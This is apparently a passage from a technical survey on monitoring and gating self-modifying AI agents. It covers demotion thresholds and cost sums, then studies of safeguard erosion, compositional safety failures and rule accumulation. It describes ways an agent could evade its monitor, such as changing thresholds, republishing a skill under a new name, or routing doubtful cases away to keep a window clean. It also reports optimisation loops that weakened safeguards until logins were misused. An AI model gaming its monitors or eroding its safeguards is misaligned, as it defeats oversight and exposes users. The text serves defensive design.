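The earlier table of window errors gives the chances of a false alarm and a miss for k = 3, 4 and 5, where k is the number of failures in 50 runs that triggers demotion. Those chances are enough to choose between the three values once we assign a loss to each false alarm and each failure. Assume that a false alarm carries a loss of 10 units and a failure a loss of c. Assume also that the skill drifts once in 5,000 runs, always at the start of a window, and that the monitor checks separate windows. The drifted skill fails on 10% of runs instead of 2%, so drift adds an average of 0.08 failures per run.

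```
cost per 5,000 runs =
    10 × 100 × (chance of a false alarm per window)
  + c × 0.08 × 50 / (chance of detection per window)

for k = 4 and c = 50:
    10 × 100 × 0.0178  +  50 × 0.08 × 50 / 0.750  =  18 + 267  =  285
```

The first line counts the false alarms in 100 windows. The second divides 50 runs by the chance that one window detects the drift to get the average number of runs before demotion.

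| k | False alarms | Runs from drift to demotion | Extra failures | Total cost, c = 1 | Total cost, c = 50 | Total cost, c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8 | 56 | 4.5 | 83 | 304 | **979** |
| 4 | 1.8 | 67 | 5.3 | 23 | **285** | 1,085 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 88 | 7.0 | **10** | 355 | 1,410 |

The best choice is k = 5 when the loss from a failure is 1, k = 4 when it is 50 and k = 3 when it is 200. Trying k = 2 and k = 6 as well does not change these answers. The best k drops from 5 to 4 at a loss of about 9, and from 4 to 3 at about 73.

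The middle case is the 20-to-1 ratio from the start of the section. Leaving a drifted skill in use for another window adds four failures. At c = 50, that is a loss of 200 units, 20 times the loss from a false alarm. The simple threshold also gave k = 4.

The best k depends on how often drift occurs as well as on the costs, so a designer needs to know both to choose k this way. If drift occurred once in 500 runs, there would be a tenth as many false alarms per drift, and k = 3 would become the best choice at a failure cost of about 7 instead of 73.

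The sums leave out several things, and some of them could change the answer:

- Drift can begin in the middle of a window. If every starting point is equally likely, the change from k = 4 to k = 3 comes at a failure cost of about 45. At a cost of 50, k = 3 is then slightly better, by 281 to 288.
- Many monitors check after every run. For k = 4, this means about 4.5 false alarms in 5,000 runs instead of 1.8, but a delay of about 42 runs instead of 67. At a failure cost of 50, the total falls to about 213, so checking more often helps more than changing k.
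- If outcomes arrive 3,000 runs late, the drifted skill causes another 240 failures whatever k is. The delay doesn't change the best k, but it does far more harm than a poor choice of k.
- The calculation covers only a rise to 10%, not smaller drift or a complete breakdown.
- It assumes that runs fail independently, that every failure costs the same and that the replacement works as well as the healthy skill did.

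A designer should therefore treat the result as a starting point and repeat the calculation with different costs. If the best k is the same for all plausible costs, their exact values don't matter. If it changes, a better estimate of the costs will help more than a more elaborate detection rule.

### The way back into use

At k = 4, the monitor raises about 1.8 false alarms for every real drift, so nearly two in three demotions would withdraw a healthy skill. This is still the right policy if a missed drift is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, but only if healthy skills can return quickly. A slow return makes a false alarm more harmful, which would justify a higher k.

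How much evidence a demoted skill needs before it is promoted again depends on how likely it is to be healthy after the alarm. A skill that has just reached four failures in a window is still about 89% likely to be healthy. Eleven clean runs on recent invoices would raise that above the required 95.2%. With a switching cost of 0.5, it would need 20. The invoices need to be recent because older ones would not contain the supplier's new layout.

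If someone finds a real cause, the skill's old record no longer applies, and the repaired version is a new candidate. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard for inspection, requires both a corrected cause and five accepted lots in a row before a producer returns from tightened to normal inspection. Requiring the correction matters because a producer that has fixed nothing, and still has 30% of its lots rejected, has a 17% chance of passing five in a row. When a buyer has stopped accepting goods altogether, the Department of Defense's standard requires corrective action before inspection resumes, at the tightened level.

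Tian and colleagues apply a similar idea to shared skills. Their system leaves the old version unchanged and tests a revised copy on two sets of recorded cases. The first set contains cases in which the old version failed, and the copy must handle all of them to show that the repair works. The second contains cases that the old version used to get right, and the copy must do at least as well on these, within a small tolerance, to show that the repair hasn't broken anything else. For the invoice skill, the first set would contain the new layout and the second would contain invoices from other suppliers. The revised skill should still go through a trial.

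### Setting the thresholds step by step

A designer can combine these results into a procedure:

1. Estimate the cost of a failure and the cost of a needless demotion for each component, including the time it takes to restore it. Use a higher failure cost if nobody can undo the component's actions.
2. Estimate how many candidates turn out to be good and how often components drift. If there are no records yet, try a range of values.
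3. Calculate the probability at which a component should be in use, and convert it into a number of test failures that the gate will allow. Add the cost of a promotion on this side.
4. Choose the demotion window and k by adding up the costs, as for the invoice skill. Add a trigger for sudden breakdowns, such as three failures in ten runs, and a comparison with the failure rate at promotion to catch slow declines.
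5. Decide what each alarm does. A weak one can require a person's approval for each action, and a stronger one can withdraw the component.
6. Set separate conditions for a return: a short test on recent cases after a false alarm, and the full gate and a new trial after a repair.
7. Replay the complete set of rules on old logs, and adjust them before they control anything.

The replay should keep the runs in their original order so that clustered failures stay together. Every alarm during a stretch when the component was healthy is false. To measure the delay, the designer can plant failures in the log, once as a sudden jump and once as a gradual rise. Shihab and colleagues' main experiment used only sudden declines, and TRAP would have looked like the better rule on that evidence alone.

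A replay needs a lot of data to show that false alarms are rare. At k = 4, the expected number of false alarms in 5,000 healthy runs is 1.8, but there is a 17% chance of seeing none, so a clean replay of that length isn't enough. The designer should also set the thresholds on one part of the log and test them on another, for the same reason that a candidate needs held-out questions. A log records only what happened under the old rules, so it can't show how a component would have performed after a demotion that didn't happen.

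The agent must not be able to change the thresholds, the cost estimates, the run records or the code that applies the rules. If it could raise k from 4 to 5, it could make drift harder to detect without touching the skill. Changing the thresholds should require a person's approval and a new replay.

Even if the settings are protected, the agent could avoid the count by publishing the same skill under a new name with a clean record. TrackRL's check for near-copies of harmful skills prevents the simplest version of this, but a reworded copy might pass. It is safer for a new version to inherit the demotions of the one it replaces until it passes the gate. The agent should also learn only that a demotion has occurred, not how close a component is to the limit. If it knew that a window already contained three failures, it could send every doubtful invoice to a person until the next window began,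 and the skill's record would look healthy.

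## Whether sound single decisions add up to a sound system

The threshold calculation for the invoice skill assumes the skill works alone. In an agent, components share instructions, use each other's outputs and guard against the same mistakes, so every change in a series can pass the gate and the agent can still end up unsafe.

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose rules let an authorised group use the bank accounts in its memory. One change adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the memory. Each change is safe without the other, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

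To look for such cases, they used existing improvement methods to write changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each pair of changes, they ran the agent with neither, with each alone and with both. They kept only the pairs in which each change alone left the agent safe and as useful as before. Applying both changes caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on banking tasks from the benchmark AgentDojo, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. The rate clearly depends on the tasks, and 2 in 11 is consistent with anything from 2% to 52%. They also found 18 failures caused by three changes together, where every pair of the three was safe.

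Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If the memory, the instructions and the tools each hold n entries, there are 3n² pairs and n³ triples of entries of different types. That is a total of 1,300 combinations for ten entries of each type and 132,500 for fifty.

### How one safeguard hides the loss of another

Deleting components can cause the same problem. Suppose an assistant keeps notes that contain several people's login details. One safeguard labels each note with its owner's name. Another tells the assistant to check a login from the notes against the user's own before using it. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, measured how often an agent misused someone else's login on tasks designed to tempt it:

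| Safeguards in place | Runs with misuse |
|---|---|
| Owner labels and login check | 0% |
| Owner labels only | 0% |
| Login check only | 0.8% |
| Neither | 69.2% |

If a platform tests each deletion against the same incumbent and then promotes both, neither test shows the danger. If it promotes one deletion before testing the other, the second test can show the danger, but only if it includes enough tasks with another person's login.

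So and colleagues call a set of safeguards protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of these tasks. They measure the remaining protection by its margin:

```
margin = the smallest number of further deletions
         that can raise the harm rate above 5%
```

The agent started with four safeguards. Two of them were instructions to check the account after logging in and to use only the requester's logins. The starting margin was 2 because deleting the labels and the login check left a harm rate of 5.8%, just over the limit. With a limit of 10%, the margin would have been 3.

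### The 27 AppWorld loops

So and colleagues then tested how well different gates preserve this margin in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In each of up to eight rounds, their software proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards at random. The gate compared the agent with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks, about four of which contained another person's login. The main agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

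| Gate | Accepts a deletion if | Deletions accepted | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The agent solves more tasks | 21 of 44 (48%) | 5 of 6 | 0.33 |
| Split-half | It does no worse on either half of the tasks and better on at least one | 19 of 43 (44%) | 2 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Paired | It wins a paired significance test at the 5% level | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 6 | 1.83 |
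| Greedy, with a partial harm check | It solves more tasks and does no new harm on a fifth of the harm tasks | 11 of 21 (52%) | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Greedy, with a full harm check | It solves more tasks and does no new harm on any of the harm tasks | 16 of 48 (33%) | 1 of 6 | 0.83 |

Most of the greedy gate's acceptances were due to noise. It accepted 63% of the deletions that left the agent protected, but it would have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. Four of the five unprotected greedy loops ended with no safeguards, and an agent in that state misused logins in 47.5% of the final test runs. The fifth kept only the instruction to use the requester's logins. Its agent did no harm in 40 final runs, although the same instruction alone had failed in 16.7% of earlier runs.

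The tests did not reveal that the margin was shrinking. The greedy, split-half and paired gates accepted 32 deletions that left the agent protected, and none of the 114 harm tasks in those tests showed new harm. Such a deletion caused new harm in about 1.6% of harm tasks on average, so a test with four harm tasks has only a 6% chance of detecting any.

With six loops per gate, the greedy gate failed significantly more often than the paired one (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple tests), but the failure rates are imprecise. The greedy gate's five failures are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%, and the paired gate's zero failures with a rate of up to 39%. The split-half gate's two failures don't reliably distinguish it from either of the others. The paired gate only slows the erosion. When So and colleagues projected its decisions forward, the chance of ending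 unprotected rose to 19% after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

The experiment can't show how often real agents lose their safeguards, because the researchers proposed a deletion in every round. When they let a language model rewrite the instructions freely, it rarely deleted a whole safeguard but more often weakened one. Of the ten edits to safety instructions that the gates accepted, seven relaxed a check.

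### When deleting a safeguard improves the score

A significance test can stop safeguard deletions that pass by luck, but not those that help the agent finish its tasks. In a simulated computer system called OpsSim, So and colleagues showed this with an agent that must clear out old files without deleting any still in use. One of its four safeguards tells it to ask a file's owner first. With only three steps allowed per task, the agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. When a paired significance test decided which deletions to accept, the agent ended unprotected in 7 of 12 loops.

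A larger test can make this worse. In a version where the owner sometimes failed to reply, asking the owner first lowered the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. With 20 tasks per test, the paired gate kept all six agents protected. With 40 tasks, there was enough evidence that deleting this safeguard raised the score, and all six lost protection.

A thorough harm check prevents immediate danger but not the loss of spare safeguards. In another six AppWorld loops, the greedy gate also checked each new version for harm in 120 runs. No loop ended unprotected, but five of the six finished with a margin of only 1. When the researchers gave the same instructions to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, agents from these loops misused logins in 21% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the paired gate. The effect was much smaller with two stronger models, so the loss matters most when an operator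 moves an agent to a cheaper model without testing it again.

### Rules that pass alone and do harm together

An agent can also get worse by adding rules. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes itself a new rule after a failure. Where possible, a gate tests the rule by replaying up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, in which the agent had done something well. The gate promotes the rule if a score on at least one failure rises by 0.05 or more and no score on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

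The replays led to 420 promotions and 383 retirements. Of the retired rules, 211 (55%) fixed the failure they were written for but harmed protected behaviour, and the other 172 fixed nothing. A gate that checked only the original failure would have promoted 631 rules, a third of which harmed protected behaviour in replay. Some of the 211 may have been good rules that failed by chance, because the agent's results vary between runs and the researchers did not measure how often a second replay gave the same result. Testing on two protected cases can also miss harm, so some of the 420 promoted rules may have been harmful too.

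One run got worse even though every rule had passed the gate. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent's score fell from 0.017 above that of an agent without the system to 0.016 below it. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the extra text may have distracted the model, but the data can't show which.

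The decline could also be chance. Its p-value is 0.02, but the researchers looked at five trends, and even if none were real, at least one would look this strong about one time in ten. Three of the five trends were upward. Over the whole run, the agent with the rules scored slightly higher than the one without them, 0.662 compared with 0.658.

The system had a second check for this kind of problem, which replayed all the saved cases under the current rules. It could easily miss this decline, because it covered only saved failures and responded only to a drop of at least 0.05 on a single case. A small loss spread over many new tasks wouldn't trigger it.

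### What careful upgrades cost

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a gate that checks how a new version of a skill fits the rest of the system before a simulated robot arm uses it. The gate checks whether the system can still call the skill, whether existing safety rules cover it, whether its behaviour has got worse, and whether the system could still recover if the skill failed. The new version then runs in a sandbox and alongside the old one before it takes control.

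They compared this process with keeping the original skills and with activating every new version at once. The table gives averages and standard deviations for the last of six upgrade rounds, over 15 runs with different random starting conditions (seeds).

| Approach | Task success | Unsafe activations | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original skills | 65.5% ± 2.8 | 0% | 10.2% ± 2.2 |
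| Activate every new version | 72.9% ± 11.9 | 60% ± 49 | 28.2% ± 25.8 |
| Check, test and monitor each version | 67.4% ± 5.4 | 0% | 9.4% ± 4.6 |

The checks reduced unsafe activations by 60 points (95% interval 33 to 87). They may have lowered task success by about 5.5 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 0.6. No unsafe activations occurred in 15 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 18%.

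Activating every new version raised task success by an average of 7.4 points over the original skills, while the checked upgrades raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that the checks preserve most of the benefit of upgrading. The safety benefit is also specific to the set-up, because the researchers had planted faults in eight of every 14 new versions, so a system that activated everything was bound to activate many bad ones.

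### Demotion in a connected system

Suppose the invoice skill uses a tool that reads dates from scanned invoices. Version 2 of the tool returns dates in a new format, so the agent rewrites the skill to handle that format, and both changes pass their tests. A month later, a monitor demotes the tool to version 1. The skill now misreads every date, although the skill itself has not changed since the rewrite. By Wang and Qi's measure, the change to the tool was easy to undo because someone had saved the old version, but that version no longer works with the rest of the agent.

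An upgrade can also damage the means of reversing it. Qin and colleagues describe a new grasping skill that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each action stays within the safety limits, but rollback relies on the alignment check. In their simulations, rollback succeeded in about 80% of 240 attempts after conditions had drifted. They estimate from recorded data that this would fall to 58% if the gate did not check for recovery before activation. Their rollback replaces one skill at a time, so it would not fix the problem with the invoice dates.

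Demotion therefore has to restore a set of versions that work together. At each promotion, a platform can save a list of every version in use, along with the results of testing them together. Returning to the last good list is the safest option, but it also removes unrelated improvements made since. If the platform records which components depend on which, it can withdraw only the tool and the skill that relies on it.

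The platform also has to recheck the components that stay in use, because the tests they passed with version 2 of the tool may not apply to version 1. Until it has done so, a person could approve their output.

Finding the right component to withdraw is harder, because the latest change may be only part of the cause. Suppose an agent loses its owner labels in March and its login check in June. Misuse starts in June and nearly stops when the login check is restored, which makes the June deletion look like the whole cause even though the missing labels also contributed. With only the login check in place, losing it again would bring the misuse back. Restoring the labels as well would give the agent a second safeguard.

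A more reliable method is to reverse each recent change in a sandbox and see whether the failures stop. In the invoice example, it took about 100 runs to tell a 10% failure rate from a 2% one, so testing ten recent changes would take about 1,000 runs, and testing all 45 pairs would take about 4,500. If two changes do harm only together, as in Bob's case, reversing either one stops the failure. The test then can't show which is at fault, and the designer can withdraw whichever is less useful.

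### Which remedies have been tested

| Remedy | Tests so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay saved cases on the whole system | Part of the Self-Healing Harness in runs on AppWorld and τ²-bench | Did not prevent the decline with GPT-5.6 Luna; no comparison without it |
| Test the agent with each safeguard removed in turn | 6 AppWorld loops and 6 OpsSim loops | No loop ended unprotected |
| Prevent changes to safety instructions | 4 AppWorld loops with free rewriting and 6 OpsSim loops | The protected instructions survived in all ten |
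| Check combinations while the agent runs | Three safety benchmarks | Combined failures fell to at most 1.27% of eligible cases |
| Cap the total change | None; only a simulation of a related rule | See below |

Testing with safeguards removed addresses lost margin most directly. The gate accepts a new version only if the agent stays protected after losing any one of its remaining safeguards. In AppWorld, this did not clearly reduce task success, and the resulting agents misused logins in 4% of runs with the weaker model. In OpsSim, the gate kept three slow safeguards, and success on ordinary tasks was 35 points lower than under the greedy gate. The gate also checks whether safeguards work, not their wording, and it let the agent weaken the login check in each of three loops with free rewriting.

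Making safety instructions read-only lowered success less. In OpsSim, So and colleagues made only the instruction to ask the owner read-only, which kept all six agents protected and lowered success by 5 points. But a designer has to know which text matters for safety. One AppWorld agent kept its read-only instructions but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks. So and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times. It left the safety rules unchanged but twice rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. The two resulting agents did no harm with the original model, but with the weaker one they misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs.

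Zhang and colleagues use a monitor that keeps a map of components that might interact and updates only the part around each change. Instead of testing every combination in advance, it checks a combination when a run uses all of its parts, before the resulting action takes effect. This required a safety check on 20% to 34% of actions. The monitor looks for dangerous combinations of components that are present, so it does not test how many safeguards the agent could lose and still be safe.

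Small losses can add up over many promotions. The gate in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* accepts a robot skill that scores within 10% of the incumbent. Seven promotions in a row at that limit would cut the score by more than half, because 0.9^7 is 0.48. A designer could cap the accumulated loss by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version and stopping all promotions once the total loss reached a limit. None of the experiments on combined changes tested such a cap.

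The nearest evidence is a simulation by So and colleagues of a gate that spreads one error allowance over the whole run. In AppWorld, the chance that the agent ended up without its safeguards stayed near zero for 200 rounds. But the gate's chance of accepting an edit that raised success by 27.5 points fell from 85% in the first round to 4% by round 64. In OpsSim, the chance of ending up without safeguards was still 60%, because deleting them raised the score. A limit on the margin an agent may lose would cover that case, but only for safeguards that someone has identified and tested.
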